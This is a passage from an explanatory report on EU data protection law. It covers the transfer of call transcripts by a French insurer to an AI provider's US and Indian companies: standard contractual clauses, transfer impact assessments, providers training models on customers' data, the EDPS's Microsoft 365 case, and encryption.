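Schrems announced a new challenge in July 2026, as Rath (2026) reported in *Datentransfers in die USA*. He plans to argue that the situation after *Trump v. Slaughter* breaches the EU Charter. According to Duball, he had not filed the case by 19 November, so web pages that describe a "Schrems III" judgment striking down the DPF are wrong.

Nash expects a future challenge to start with a complaint to a national authority and reach the Court of Justice through a national court, as Schrems's earlier cases did. That route is slow, but it would let the Court examine how the American safeguards have worked since 2023, which the General Court could not do in *Latombe*.

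### What an annulment would and would not stop

An annulment would remove the legal basis for every transfer that relied on the DPF alone. Exporters might have no time to adjust, since the Court allowed no transition period when it struck down Privacy Shield. A withdrawal by the Commission could be less disruptive, because a repeal under Article 45 has no retroactive effect and the Commission could presumably set it to take effect some months later.

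The Court's reasons would determine whether other transfers to the United States could continue. Christakis and colleagues point out that standard contractual clauses, which most EU-US transfers already use, do not depend on the FTC, so they could remain available if the Court objected only to the FTC's loss of independence. European authorities supervise the exporter, individuals can enforce the contract, and the exporter must stop transferring data if the importer cannot comply. Europeans could still complain to the DPRC, because a separate designation by the US Attorney General gives them access to it.

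If the Court objected to surveillance or to the DPRC, transfers under the clauses would also be harder to justify, because an exporter that uses them has to consider the same American law and could no longer rely on safeguards the Court had found insufficient. All four of Latombe's grounds are objections of this kind. His appeal has caused less alarm than *Trump v. Slaughter*, but a ruling in his favour could do more damage to transatlantic transfers.

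Some data flows would continue in either case. Article 49 could still permit occasional transfers that are necessary for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking. The judgment would also not affect activities that are not transfers, such as direct collection of data by a company with no EU establishment or the use of a downloaded model in Lyon.

An insurer that uses a US provider should have a fallback ready, as Zivkovic, Aleksiev and Holmstrand (2026) advise in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*. It could sign standard contractual clauses now, with a term that brings them into effect if the adequacy decision ceases to apply. Without a fallback, it would risk the kind of gap in transfer safeguards for which the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber.

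## What do standard contractual clauses require of the exporter and the provider?

No adequacy decision covers India, so the provider's Irish subsidiary needs another transfer tool before support engineers in India can open the French insurer's transcripts. It will probably use standard contractual clauses (SCCs). The US parent may need them too if the Data Privacy Framework (DPF) is invalidated. The European Commission's official Q&A, *New Standard Contractual Clauses*, cites a 2019 survey in which 88% of respondents named SCCs as their top method for transfers abroad.

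The current standard contractual clauses are in the annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). The exporter and importer can include the clauses in a larger contract and add protections, but they may not change the wording except to choose options and fill in the annexes. If they keep to these limits, they need no authorisation from a data protection authority. The clauses override any conflicting term in the parties' other agreements, so a provider cannot use its general conditions to exclude liability for breaching the clauses.

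### Who signs with whom

The parties combine the common clauses with one of four modules, depending on their roles. Module One covers transfers from one controller to another, Module Two from a controller to its processor, Module Three from a processor to a sub-processor, and Module Four from a processor in Europe to the foreign controller that hired it.

| Link | Contract | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
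| Insurer to Irish subsidiary | Ordinary Article 28 contract, because the data stays in the EEA | Insurer and Irish subsidiary |
| Irish subsidiary to US parent | Module Three, unless they rely on the DPF | Irish subsidiary and US parent |
| Irish subsidiary to Indian group company | Module Three | Irish subsidiary and Indian company |
| US parent to Indian group company, under SCCs | The Indian company joins the existing clauses, or signs a contract with the same protections | US parent and Indian company, plus the Irish subsidiary if the Indian company joins its clauses |
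| Insurer straight to a US provider with no Irish company in between | Module Two, unless they rely on the DPF | Insurer and US provider |
| Spanish cloud host back to its Mexican client | Module Four | Host and client |

The insurer therefore signs no contract with the companies in the United States and India. *EU Standard Contractual Clauses and Transfer Impact Assessment*, a guide by the Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing, calls this the delegation model and stresses that the controller remains responsible for the transfer. Modules Two and Three already contain the terms that Article 28 requires, so the Irish subsidiary and the Indian company do not need a second contract for those terms. If the Irish subsidiary instead relies on the DPF for transfers to its US parent, it still needs an Article 28 contract with the parent.

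Two companies may need more than one module if the importer is a processor for some of the data and a controller for the rest. Module Three would not cover a US parent that kept the transcripts to train its own models.

Module Four can be much less demanding than the other modules. If the Spanish host only sends back what its Mexican client supplied, the parties can skip the clauses on local law and government requests, because the data was already under Mexican jurisdiction. Those clauses apply to everything the host sends if it adds data it collected in Europe.

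### What the provider promises

Under Module Three, the US parent may process the transcripts only on the insurer's documented instructions, which the Irish subsidiary passes on, and only for the purposes listed in an annex. "Fine-tuning a model for the insurer's sole use" would limit the parent more clearly than "providing and improving our services", whose scope the parties could dispute. The annex must also describe whose data the parties are transferring, how long the parent will keep it and which extra restrictions apply to sensitive data such as callers' health details. Another annex lists the security measures that the parent actually uses.

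Only staff who strictly need the data to perform the contract may access it, which should rule out giving every support engineer in India a permanent login. The insurer can have the Irish subsidiary audit the importer and, if necessary, inspect its premises.

When the service ends, the importer must certify that it has deleted or returned the data. The clauses do not mention model weights. If a fine-tuned model still contains personal data, which the EDPB thinks is possible, the duty to delete seems to cover the importer's copies of the model as well as the transcripts.

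**Sub-processors.** The clauses carry over Article 28's rules on sub-processors, and the parties keep a list of those the insurer has authorised. When a machine-learning service calls another company's tool while answering, that company belongs on the list if it processes callers' data on the provider's behalf. Helbing often sees lists that omit hosting companies or give a brand name instead of the legal entity.

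**Onward transfers.** The importer may pass data to a third party outside the EU only on the insurer's instructions. In most cases the recipient must also accept the clauses, be in a country with an adequacy decision or provide some other Article 46 safeguard. In November 2026 the EDPB welcomed the Commission's decision to also accept the model clauses of the Council of Europe and the Ibero-American Data Protection Network for onward transfers. A US provider could therefore use the Ibero-American text with a labelling contractor in Colombia, if it meets the Commission's conditions.

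### When a government asks for the data

Suppose a US agency orders the parent to hand over some transcripts. Under Clause 15, the parent must promptly notify the Irish subsidiary, which tells the insurer. Where possible, the parent must also notify the customers concerned. It must check whether the order is lawful and, if there are reasonable grounds to think it is not, challenge it and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. If the parent loses, it may disclose only the minimum that the order allows.

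The parent judges the order mainly by American law. An order can be lawful in the United States but disproportionate by EU standards, and Clause 15 would then give the parent few grounds to challenge it. The parties have to address that problem under Clause 14, on local laws, before the transfer begins.

If the order also forbids the parent to tell anyone, the parent must try to have the prohibition lifted and must give the Irish subsidiary whatever general statistics on requests the law permits. The European Commission notes that, under Clause 16, the parent can also say, without explaining why, that it can no longer comply with the clauses. The Irish subsidiary would then know enough to stop sending data. But a parent under a strict secrecy order might reasonably fear that even this message would reveal too much.

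### What the insurer's customers can enforce

Customers do not sign the clauses, but they can enforce many of them as third-party beneficiaries, meaning people who gain rights under a contract between others. They can enforce the limits on the purposes for which their data may be used, the security duties and most of the rules on government access, but not the terms on audits or on authorising sub-processors, which concern only the companies. Customers can also ask for a free copy of the clauses, including the completed annexes, although the companies may black out business secrets.

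The vet can complain to the CNIL or sue in France. The importer agrees in advance to both routes and to the CNIL's power to investigate it and order remedies. Under Modules Two and Three, the exporter is also liable to her for damage that the importer or its sub-processor causes by breaching her rights.

That liability may matter more to her than any other term. If an engineer in India leaked her transcript, she could claim compensation from the Irish subsidiary in a French court. A judgment against the Indian company alone might be of little use unless an Indian court enforced it.

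### Why signing is not enough

Standard contractual clauses do not bind governments, which do not sign them. A contract between a company in Dublin and one in Bangalore cannot stop the Indian police from ordering the Bangalore company to hand over a file, and no one can enforce the contract against the police. Yet Article 46 of the GDPR allows a transfer under such clauses only if people have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. On this view, no private contract can guarantee these against a government.

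The EU Court of Justice considered this objection in *Schrems II*, a case about Facebook's transfers from Ireland to the United States. The court agreed that the clauses could not bind foreign authorities, but upheld the Commission's decision on the older SCCs then in use (CJEU, 2020).

The court held that people whose data is transferred under SCCs are entitled to essentially equivalent protection, just as they are under an adequacy decision. The assessment of that protection must cover both the contract and the destination country's legal system, particularly its authorities' access to the data. The clauses are a general text for use in every country, so the Commission does not find any particular country safe by adopting them. The contract may be enough by itself in some countries, but in others the parties will have to add to it.

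The exporter has to check the destination case by case, with the importer's help, and supply whatever protection is missing. If it cannot, it must stop the transfer, and if it does not, the data protection authority must intervene. The court considered the Commission's decision valid because it contained mechanisms for achieving the necessary protection (Wahl, 2020, *EU-US Data Transfers*).

The clauses do not need to bind the foreign state as long as they make the companies stop transferring data when the state demands too much. This answers the objection well for data that the exporter has not yet sent, but less well for data already abroad. If the exporter terminates the contract over a breach, the importer must return or delete the data, but local law may forbid this, leaving only the importer's promise to keep protecting it. The importer also cannot warn the exporter when an agency taps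 a cable without the importer's knowledge.

The court's solution also demands a lot of exporters. An ordinary insurer is expected to reach a sound view of Indian surveillance law with the help of a questionnaire and perhaps a local law firm. The Commission negotiated with the US government and had far more expertise than most companies, yet it twice approved an American scheme that the court then struck down.

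### The transfer impact assessment

Clause 14 makes the court's check a contractual duty. Both parties warrant that they have no reason to believe that the destination's laws and practices prevent the importer from meeting its obligations under the clauses. They must document their reasons in a transfer impact assessment and show it to the data protection authority on request. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) divide the work into six steps, which the Irish subsidiary could apply to its Indian support team as follows.

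#### Mapping the transfer and choosing the tool

The subsidiary records who in India can open which files, and whether the Indian company passes anything on. It also asks whether the engineers need the data. If they could repair the service using error logs without customers' words, the subsidiary should give them only those logs, which would avoid much of the transfer.

The subsidiary then identifies the transfer tool. If an adequacy decision covered the recipient, the assessment could end here, as it does for a US parent that belongs to the Data Privacy Framework (DPF). For the transfer to India, the subsidiary chooses Module Three of the standard contractual clauses and continues the assessment.

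#### Assessing law and practice

Government access is compatible with the clauses if the law allowing it respects the essence of fundamental rights and goes no further than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, for instance to investigate crime. The subsidiary has to find out which Indian laws let authorities demand or intercept data, whether they apply to a company that provides technical support, who reviews the demands, and whether a person in France has any remedy. It must include laws that let authorities reach the data without involving the importer, because those laws can also make the clauses ineffective (DataGuidance, 2021).

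The exporter then compares the law with practice, since a country's agencies may ignore good statutes. If a country has a problematic statute that nobody applies to data of this kind, the EDPB lets the exporter proceed without further measures, provided it can demonstrate this in a detailed report. If the statute might well apply, the exporter must add protection or give up the transfer.

Exporters and authorities disagree most about what evidence is good enough. Companies often argue that a transfer is safe because the risk is low, for example because no agency in Delhi is likely to be interested in information about a French vet's wrist. According to Thomas Helbing, the EDPB does not accept a general risk assessment based only on the parties' own view of their case. It wants relevant, objective and verifiable sources, such as court rulings and reports by oversight bodies. The Commission's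 decision on the clauses gives companies some support. It lets them consider the absence of requests in the same sector and, under strict conditions, their own documented experience. A support company's record of never having received a request is therefore useful evidence, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

Helbing suggests asking the importer whether it has received official requests and how it answered them, whether it ever cooperates with security agencies voluntarily, how it encrypts the data, and to whom it passes the data. The importer's legal representative should confirm the answers where possible. Under Clause 14, the importer must make its best efforts to provide relevant information.

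#### Adding measures

If the clauses are not enough, the exporter looks for supplementary measures. These can be contractual, such as a stricter duty to report requests, or organisational, such as requiring two people to approve each opening of a file. But the importer's contractual promises do not bind a foreign agency, so the outcome often depends on technical measures, which are hard to apply when a service needs the text in readable form to process it.

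The fifth step covers formalities. Measures that only add protection need no approval. If a measure contradicts the clauses, the contract no longer counts as SCCs and needs authorisation from a data protection authority.

#### Reassessing

The assessment has to be updated when the law changes. Helbing recommends a review at least every 24 months, and earlier if there is a specific reason. An assessment of US law from 2025, for example, would not mention *Trump v. Slaughter*. If the subsidiary had to use SCCs for its US parent, it could count the safeguards of Executive Order 14086 in the transfer's favour, because they do not depend on DPF membership. It would have to review the assessment if a president weakened those safeguards.

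#### Who does the work

The insurer remains responsible as controller, even though the Irish subsidiary signs the clauses and knows far more about the Indian company. Helbing thinks the insurer can adopt the subsidiary's assessment after a plausibility check. The insurer should at least see whether the assessment examines Indian law or only repeats the provider's security policy.

Some providers will not share their assessment. The insurer might then ask for warranties and an indemnity, but Helbing would accept that only for small amounts of non-sensitive data. This limit would rule out that option for 200,000 conversations in which people discuss their health.

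### The duty to suspend

The exporter must suspend the transfer if it concludes that no safeguards can ensure appropriate protection, if the importer breaches the clauses or reports that it can no longer comply, or if the data protection authority orders a suspension. The exporter can terminate the part of the contract that concerns personal data if the importer does not restore compliance within a reasonable time of no more than a month. If the importer merely has doubts about a new law, it must tell the exporter, which must promptly look for measures to solve the problem.

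The insurer could probably manage without Indian support for a while. Suspending the transfer to the United States would be harder if its chatbot runs there, and harder still if the contract gives it no way to move the fine-tuned model elsewhere. An exporter with no alternative will be tempted to judge the foreign law leniently, so it has reason to arrange one before signing, particularly as authorities check these assessments. In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission found TikTok's assessment of Chinese law inadequate.

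### Importers that the GDPR already binds

Article 1 of the European Commission's decision limits the 2021 clauses to importers whose processing of the data is not subject to the GDPR. The Commission explains that for importers that are subject to it, the clauses would duplicate some of the regulation's duties and deviate from others. But the EDPB counts sending data to these importers as a transfer, so the exporter needs a transfer tool that the Commission has not supplied.

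A US company that offers its own chatbot to Europeans and receives their data from a European partner could easily be in this position. The insurer's chain may be affected too. The US parent has an establishment in the EU, its Irish subsidiary, and the parent's work on the transcripts is arguably "inextricably linked" to the subsidiary's sales. If so, Article 3(1) binds the parent directly and the 2021 clauses do not officially fit.

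The Commission has promised a separate set of clauses for these importers. According to Reed Smith's *European Commission plans a public consultation for the new standard contractual clauses*, the Commission planned to consult the public in the last quarter of 2024. In December of that year, RPC's *New Standard Contractual Clauses for data importers outside the EAA* (2024) still described the clauses as under development. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

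Until it does, the DPF solves the problem for American companies that have joined. For others, Helbing considers the existing clauses a possible stopgap. An authority could object that the clauses are not an approved safeguard for such an importer, but it would be odd to punish a company for promising more protection than required in the wrong form. Using no transfer tool is riskier, as Uber's fine shows.

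A cautious exporter could instead draft its own clauses and ask its data protection authority to approve them under Article 46(3)(a). The EDPB (2026) describes how national authorities cooperate on such approvals. Custom clauses would suit a large provider with thousands of customers better than a single insurer.

### Other safeguards under Article 46

**Binding corporate rules** suit multinational groups. A provider whose rules for processors have been approved could use them for transfers from Ireland to its American and Indian companies, without separate SCCs for each pair of companies. The rules must give individuals enforceable rights. They do not cover companies outside the group, such as an independent labelling contractor. In October 2026 the EDPB issued opinions on draft Irish decisions about the rules of the large Indian technology company HCL Tech Group. In November it adopted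 its final recommendations on rules for processors, which groups with existing approved rules must also follow.

Codes of conduct let an industry commit to common rules. The EU Cloud CoC's *Advancing Cross-Border Compliance* describes a draft transfer module for cloud companies that act as processors for business customers. The draft was still under revision and had not yet gone to the supervisory authority, so a provider cannot yet rely on it in place of SCCs.

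Certification became usable in April 2026, when the EDPB approved the Europrivacy scheme for use in transfers. According to InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026), this route was purely theoretical until then. An independent body examines the foreign importer, which must also make binding commitments. According to PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool*, the importer must let individuals enforce the rules against it and accept audits by European authorities. It may process the data only while its certificate is valid, and must return or delete the data if it loses the certificate.

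All of these tools still require an assessment of local law. The reasoning in *Schrems II* applies to them too, because a corporate code or a certificate does not bind an Indian agency any more than a contract does.

### Why the Article 49 exceptions rarely fit training data

The exceptions in Article 49 require neither an adequacy decision nor safeguards, so authorities interpret them narrowly. They work best for individual cases. If a French policyholder breaks a leg in Thailand, her insurer can send her details to the hospital there because the transfer is necessary to perform its contract with her.

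Fine-tuning is different because the insurer can perform each customer's policy without sending old conversations to Virginia. The transfer is useful to the insurer but not necessary for the contract. Recital 111 also limits this exception to occasional transfers. A single upload might count as occasional, but regular uploads of new transcripts for retraining would not, just as Uber's continuous transfers did not.

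Explicit consent has different problems. The customer must agree to the transfer itself, so consent to "the use of AI" is too vague. She must be free to refuse, and the insurer would have to remove her transcripts from the file if she did. The employee who took the call may not feel free to refuse, because the insurer pays his wages. The transcripts also mention people who were not on the call, such as a neighbour who caused an accident, and the insurer may have no way to reach them.

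Customers can also withdraw consent at any time. Deleting one customer's transcript from a training file is easy, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it may require retraining the model. An insurer that relied on consent would face that possibility whenever a customer withdrew it.

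## What changes when the provider trains its own models on customers' data?

The insurer's contracts are written on the assumption that the provider only follows the insurer's instructions. The provider is still doing that if it fine-tunes a model on the 200,000 transcripts for the insurer's sole use. But it may also want to use the transcripts to train the models it sells to everyone, since real conversations between companies and their customers are hard to find on the public web. This training could run on the same servers with the same code, so the insurer might not notice.

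### How the provider becomes a controller

When the provider fine-tunes a model on the insurer's instructions, the insurer has decided what the training is for and which data to use. A provider that uses the transcripts to improve a general model is pursuing its own purpose, and it normally also decides which transcripts to use and how long to keep them. This makes it a controller for that use.

If the insurer never agreed to the training, Article 28(10) makes the provider a controller, and the EDPB adds in its guidelines on controllers and processors that the provider can face sanctions for exceeding its instructions. If the insurer did agree, the provider has not exceeded its instructions, but it is still a controller because it is using the data for its own purpose.

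Some contracts try to avoid this result by having the customer "instruct" the provider to do what the provider wants. According to Lewis Silkin's *CNIL Opines on Processors’ Ability to Reuse Personal Data*, processors have claimed that the controller told them to anonymise the data, and have then used the anonymised data for their own purposes. But anonymising the transcripts is processing of personal data, and the provider would be doing it for its own benefit. The law firm DAC Beachcroft advises processors to consider a controller's obligations whenever they use customer data for anything beyond delivering the service.

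### What the insurer must do before it agrees

In January 2022 the CNIL issued guidance for processors that want to reuse a customer's data to improve their products or develop new ones. As Cooley's *France issues processor guidelines on reusing personal data* points out, the conditions are particularly burdensome for the original controller, here the insurer. Together with the GDPR's general rules, they would require these steps:

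1. **Test whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.** Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists the factors, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned. The CNIL thinks that improving a cloud service could pass this test with appropriate safeguards, but that marketing to the people in the data most likely would not, according to Pinsent Masons.
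2. **Give permission in writing for the specific use.** The CNIL does not accept a general authorisation in advance. A standard term that lets a provider use customer content "to improve our services" would therefore not be enough.
3. **Check the legal basis.** The insurer needs one for disclosing the transcripts to a new controller, and the provider needs its own for training on them.
4. **Tell customers beforehand.** The insurer has to explain the new purpose and whether customers can object. It can leave this to the provider in some cases where the provider already processes their contact details, as the law firm Herzog explains. The provider also owes people a notice of its own as a controller.
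5. **Replace the transfer tool.** For a US parent that acts as a controller, the companies would need the controller-to-controller module of the standard contractual clauses or the Data Privacy Framework.

The insurer would probably fail at the first or third step. A vet who reports a broken wrist expects the insurer to use the call to handle her claim, and perhaps to train its staff. She has little reason to expect that an American company will use it to improve a product for other businesses. Because information about her injury is health data, the insurer would also need an exception under Article 9, such as her explicit consent, even if the new purpose were compatible. If the insurer had originally relied on consent to record the calls, it could not use the CNIL's compatibility test and would probably have to ask for consent again.

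The provider would most likely rely on its legitimate interests for the parts of the transcripts that contain no sensitive data. Under guidelines that the EDPB adopted for consultation in October 2024, processing may not be necessary if a less intrusive alternative would be just as effective. The provider would therefore have to explain why it could not use invented conversations or ones from volunteers. It would also have to weigh its interests against the callers' interests, taking their reasonable expectations into account.

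The insurer does not have to do any of this, because it can refuse to let the provider train on the data. But a refusal only works if the contract clearly forbids that use.

### What providers' terms promise

The type of account often determines whether a provider trains on customers' data. In 2025 OpenAI could train on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out. It did not train by default on data from its business plans or its API, the interface that customers' software uses to call a model. It normally kept API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

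Anthropic also treated consumer and business customers differently in August 2025, when it began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. If users agreed, it could keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to its business plans or its API. Google let human reviewers read some conversations with its consumer Gemini app, and kept the reviewed ones for up to three years even if the user deleted them. It promised business customers of its Workspace software that it would not train its general models on their data without permission.

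All three companies published lists of their sub-processors and offered business customers a data processing agreement that included standard contractual clauses. Consumer accounts came with no such agreement. If the legal assistant from the earlier example pastes a client's letter into a personal account, the law firm may therefore have no Article 28 contract with the provider and no control over the training setting.

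Providers can change such terms, so the insurer's contract should fix the version that applies. The insurer should also check the limits of any promise about training. A provider that does not train on business data "by default" may still do so if an administrator changes a setting or an employee rates an answer. A promise not to train "foundation models" may still allow the provider to train smaller models that filter or rank answers.

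Broad words such as "improvement" cause the most trouble, and the fullest official analysis of them concerns office software.

### The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 includes Word, Outlook and Teams, along with the cloud services that support them. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, began investigating how the European Commission used Microsoft 365. The Commission had just signed a new licensing agreement with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, which other EU institutions could also use. The data protection regulation for EU institutions has rules on processors and transfers that closely resemble the GDPR's.

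The EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (March 2024) found that the Commission had failed to specify what personal data Microsoft could collect and why, and had not ensured adequate protection for data sent abroad.

#### Vague purposes

The agreement let Microsoft process personal data to provide its services, and defined providing them to include "ongoing improvement". In its full decision, the EDPS (2024) objected that nobody could tell what this covered. "Making improvements to user productivity" might mean adding keyboard shortcuts or analysing how much time employees spend in meetings.

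The Commission replied that a contract for such a complex service had to be somewhat general, and explained what it understood the words to mean, such as more effective screening for malicious software. The EDPS answered that an explanation given to a regulator does not bind Microsoft. If the contract leaves the purpose open, the processor can partly determine it. The Commission's explanation also showed that more precise wording was possible.

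The Commission and Microsoft read their agreement differently. The Commission said that Microsoft could use its data for troubleshooting only in services the Commission subscribed to. A letter from Microsoft, which the Commission itself had cited, suggested that troubleshooting extended to other online services.

The EDPS also found it unclear whether the agreement allowed Microsoft to train machine-learning models. Microsoft described data analysis as a "computing mechanism" that could support the agreed purposes, and mentioned a feature that predicts what a user will type next. The EDPS concluded that a contract must say so if the processing involves artificial intelligence or data analytics. It did not need to establish whether Microsoft had trained a model on the Commission's data.

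By the same reasoning, an insurer's contract that permits "service improvement" does not authorise model training clearly enough for the provider to rely on that permission, but it does not clearly forbid training either.

#### A processor in name only

Microsoft also used data for what the agreement called its business operations. After a December 2023 amendment, these were billing, calculating commissions for staff and partners, internal reporting and forecasting, and financial reporting. The agreement described Microsoft as a processor for all these purposes and stated that the Commission "instructs" it to calculate the necessary statistics.

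The EDPS decided that Microsoft was a controller for all four. It would be hard to hold the Commission responsible for how Microsoft pays its salespeople or forecasts its revenue. Microsoft had also indicated that it accepted a controller's responsibilities for the same kind of processing, though customers could regard it as a processor if they preferred. The decision quotes a Microsoft remark, "We will use data to the max, within what the law allows us," which the Dutch Ministry of Justice reported in 2019.

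Microsoft argued that its business operations used only anonymous statistics, such as the number of users who had sent at least one email in a month. The EDPS rejected this because Microsoft kept the underlying records and the tables linking pseudonyms to users. The finding about Microsoft's role does not depend on treating a monthly count across a large institution as personal data, which seems strict. Microsoft had to process individual users' records to produce the count, and did so for its own ends. A provider that strips names from transcripts before training on them is in much the same position.

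#### Transfers, and what changed

The EDPS found that the Commission, which itself adopts the standard contractual clauses, had signed them with Microsoft's US parent without mapping the transfers or completing a transfer impact assessment. The Commission did not know which data would go to which recipients in which countries, so it could not judge what extra protection was necessary.

The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and ordered it to bring its use of Microsoft 365 into compliance by 9 December 2024. From that date, the Commission also had to suspend all data flows to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors in countries without an adequacy decision. The Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

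The Commission meanwhile renegotiated, and in July 2025 *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025) confirmed that it had remedied the infringements. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had taken measures to keep them specified if Microsoft changed how its services work. Its instructions now also bound Microsoft's affiliates and sub-processors. Wiewiórowski concluded that they process the data only to provide the services to the Commission, except for compatible purposes in the public interest and to meet certain legal obligations. That should rule out training models for other customers, although the letter does not discuss artificial intelligence.

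The amended contract also lists the countries to which data may go. Microsoft had moved more of its processing and staff into Europe, and documents showed that transfers to countries without an adequacy decision had become occasional and small. For the remaining transfers, the Commission relies on an exception for important reasons of public interest. A private insurer would struggle to use the equivalent GDPR exception for transfers made for its customer service.

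EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) cautions that the closure covers only the provisions the EDPS had examined and does not confirm the Commission's overall compliance. The Commission has offered the improved terms to other EU institutions that use the same agreement. Although the Commission is one of Europe's most powerful customers, it obtained these terms only after a regulator's order and more than four years after the investigation began.

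### What the insurer must know about sub-processors

The Commission's failure to map its transfers is a common one, because the customer deals with one company while several others handle the data. Denmark's data protection authority asked the EDPB how far down the chain a controller has to look. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor available at all times, however low the risk. The first processor should supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date.

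The EDPB's *Avis 22/2024 relatif à certaines obligations* (2024), the French version of the opinion, gives the reasons in full. Under a 2023 EU Court of Justice judgment about the Austrian postal service, a customer who asks who has received her data is generally entitled to the recipients' names. The controller also has to react quickly if a sub-processor leaks data, and if one company in the chain goes bankrupt, it may need to contact the next.

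The insurer therefore needs more than a list reading "affiliates and selected partners". If the US parent hires a company to label transcripts, and that company uses freelancers through an agency in a third country, the insurer should know about the agency too. The insurer should also receive a description of what each company does with the data.

The duty to check these companies is more flexible. The insurer must verify that each offers sufficient guarantees, but it can rely on what its provider tells it unless the information seems incomplete or wrong, or raises questions. It should check more closely where the risk is high, as it probably is with recorded conversations about people's health. It does not have to routinely collect every sub-processor's contract.

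For transfers further down the chain, the exporter prepares the documents and the insurer assesses them. The documents include a map of which data goes where and why, including by remote access. The insurer should receive this map before the new sub-processor starts work. If the transfer rests on an adequacy decision, the EDPB asks the insurer to check only that the decision is in force and covers the transfer. The insurer need not examine the destination's rules on onward transfers, because the European Commission has already done so.

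Many controllers complain that they have little practical influence over a large provider's choice of sub-processors. The EDPB replies that they remain responsible anyway. This position is legally consistent, but an insurer that objects to one sub-processor on a list shared by thousands of customers may have no real choice but to stop using the provider.

### What the insurer can verify

The insurer can check anything the provider has put in writing. It can compare the purposes in the contract with those in the provider's privacy policy, and its administrators can inspect their account's training and retention settings. Audit reports can show whether the provider has procedures for separating customers' data from its training sets.

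It is much harder to check whether the provider follows those procedures. The insurer could plant a few invented customers in its transcripts, with details that appear nowhere else, and later ask the provider's public models about them. If a model reproduced those details, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but finding no trace of them would prove little, because models do not reproduce most of their training data.

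The insurer also has to trust the provider's account of what it logs, which employees read the logs and whether anything derived from them reaches another team. Even the EDPS, which can legally demand information, learned only a small share of the types of personal data in the logs that Microsoft's services generated. When it closed the case, it relied on documents the Commission had submitted, and some of the measures had been scheduled but not yet carried out.

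The insurer can reduce how much it has to trust the provider. Before uploading the transcripts, it could delete health details that the model does not need. It could also insist on a contract term that forbids any training for other customers' benefit, including on anonymised or aggregated versions of the transcripts. If the provider refuses to sign, it may want to keep the option of such training, which the insurer would not have learned from an audit report.

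## Can encryption or an EU data centre keep the data out of foreign authorities' reach?

A contract can forbid the provider to train on the insurer's transcripts, but it cannot stop a foreign government from demanding them. If the provider holds only encrypted files and the key is in Lyon, it can hand over little of use. Many providers also offer to keep customers' data in European data centres, but this may not give the same protection.

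Such measures matter most when an exporter relies on standard contractual clauses and finds the destination's surveillance laws too intrusive. This could be true of the transfer to the support engineers in India. An exporter sending data to a US parent that belongs to the Data Privacy Framework (DPF) does not currently have to add such measures, but it might have to if the framework were invalidated.

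### What the EDPB accepts

In its 2021 recommendations on supplementary measures, the EDPB examined seven use cases and found technical measures that could work in five of them.

| Use case | Can technical measures work? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encrypted storage abroad, such as a backup | Yes | The keys stay with the exporter, or with someone it trusts in the EEA or an equally protective country |
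| 2. Pseudonymised data sent for analysis | Yes | Nobody abroad, including the authorities, can work out who the people are |
| 3. Data that the authorities of the importer's country could intercept on its way to the importer | Yes | The encryption withstands those authorities |
| 4. A recipient with a duty of secrecy, such as a doctor or lawyer | Yes | Local law exempts the recipient from demands for the data |
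| 5. Data split between processors in different countries | Yes | No part identifies anyone, and the countries' authorities do not combine the parts |
| 6. A cloud provider that needs readable data | None known | Problematic laws apply to the transfer in practice |
| 7. A company abroad that opens readable data for business purposes, including remotely | None known | Problematic laws apply to the transfer in practice |

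An insurer that keeps a backup of its transcripts in Virginia could meet the conditions of the first case with ordinary software. It must encrypt the files before sending them, and US agencies must be unable to break the encryption for as long as the contents need to stay secret. The EDPB adds this second condition because an agency could copy an encrypted file now and wait until quantum computers or new code-breaking methods can decrypt it.

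In the sixth case, the EDPB was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure", though it did not rule out that later technology might provide one. Encrypting the connection and the disk is not enough if the provider holds the keys. The same problem arises if the Indian engineers need to read callers' words to repair the service.

These two cases apply only where the exporter's transfer impact assessment has found that foreign authorities have excessive powers that reach this kind of data in practice, so they are not a general ban on foreign cloud services.

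### Why a model needs readable text

A language model replaces each token of a prompt with a list of numbers learned in training. Those numbers reflect how the token relates to others, so the numbers for "wrist" are closer to those for "ankle" than to those for "invoice". Good encryption removes these patterns, so an ordinary model cannot make use of encrypted text. Fine-tuning also requires unencrypted text, because the software compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the weights accordingly.

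Ordinary training and inference therefore belong to the sixth use case. The encryption "in transit and at rest" that providers advertise protects the text on its way to the server and on the disk, but the server decrypts the text to process it. Some providers let customers keep the keys in their own vault. The insurer can then lock its stored files by withdrawing the key, but the service must be able to decrypt them while the model is running.

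According to *Rapport n° 199*, a report for the French Senate (Richard, 2025), France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI does not regard encryption, anonymisation or splitting the data as sufficient protection against foreign laws. One reason is that customers usually keep their encryption keys in the cloud too. An insurer can keep the keys to its backups outside the cloud, but not the keys to data that an ordinary hosted model processes.

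### Replacing names before upload

The cheapest alternative is for the insurer to pseudonymise the text in Lyon before sending it to the provider. The provider's model processes the coded text, and the insurer's own computer puts the real details back into the answer. This requires little extra computing, and many tasks, such as summarising a complaint, do not depend on the caller's name.

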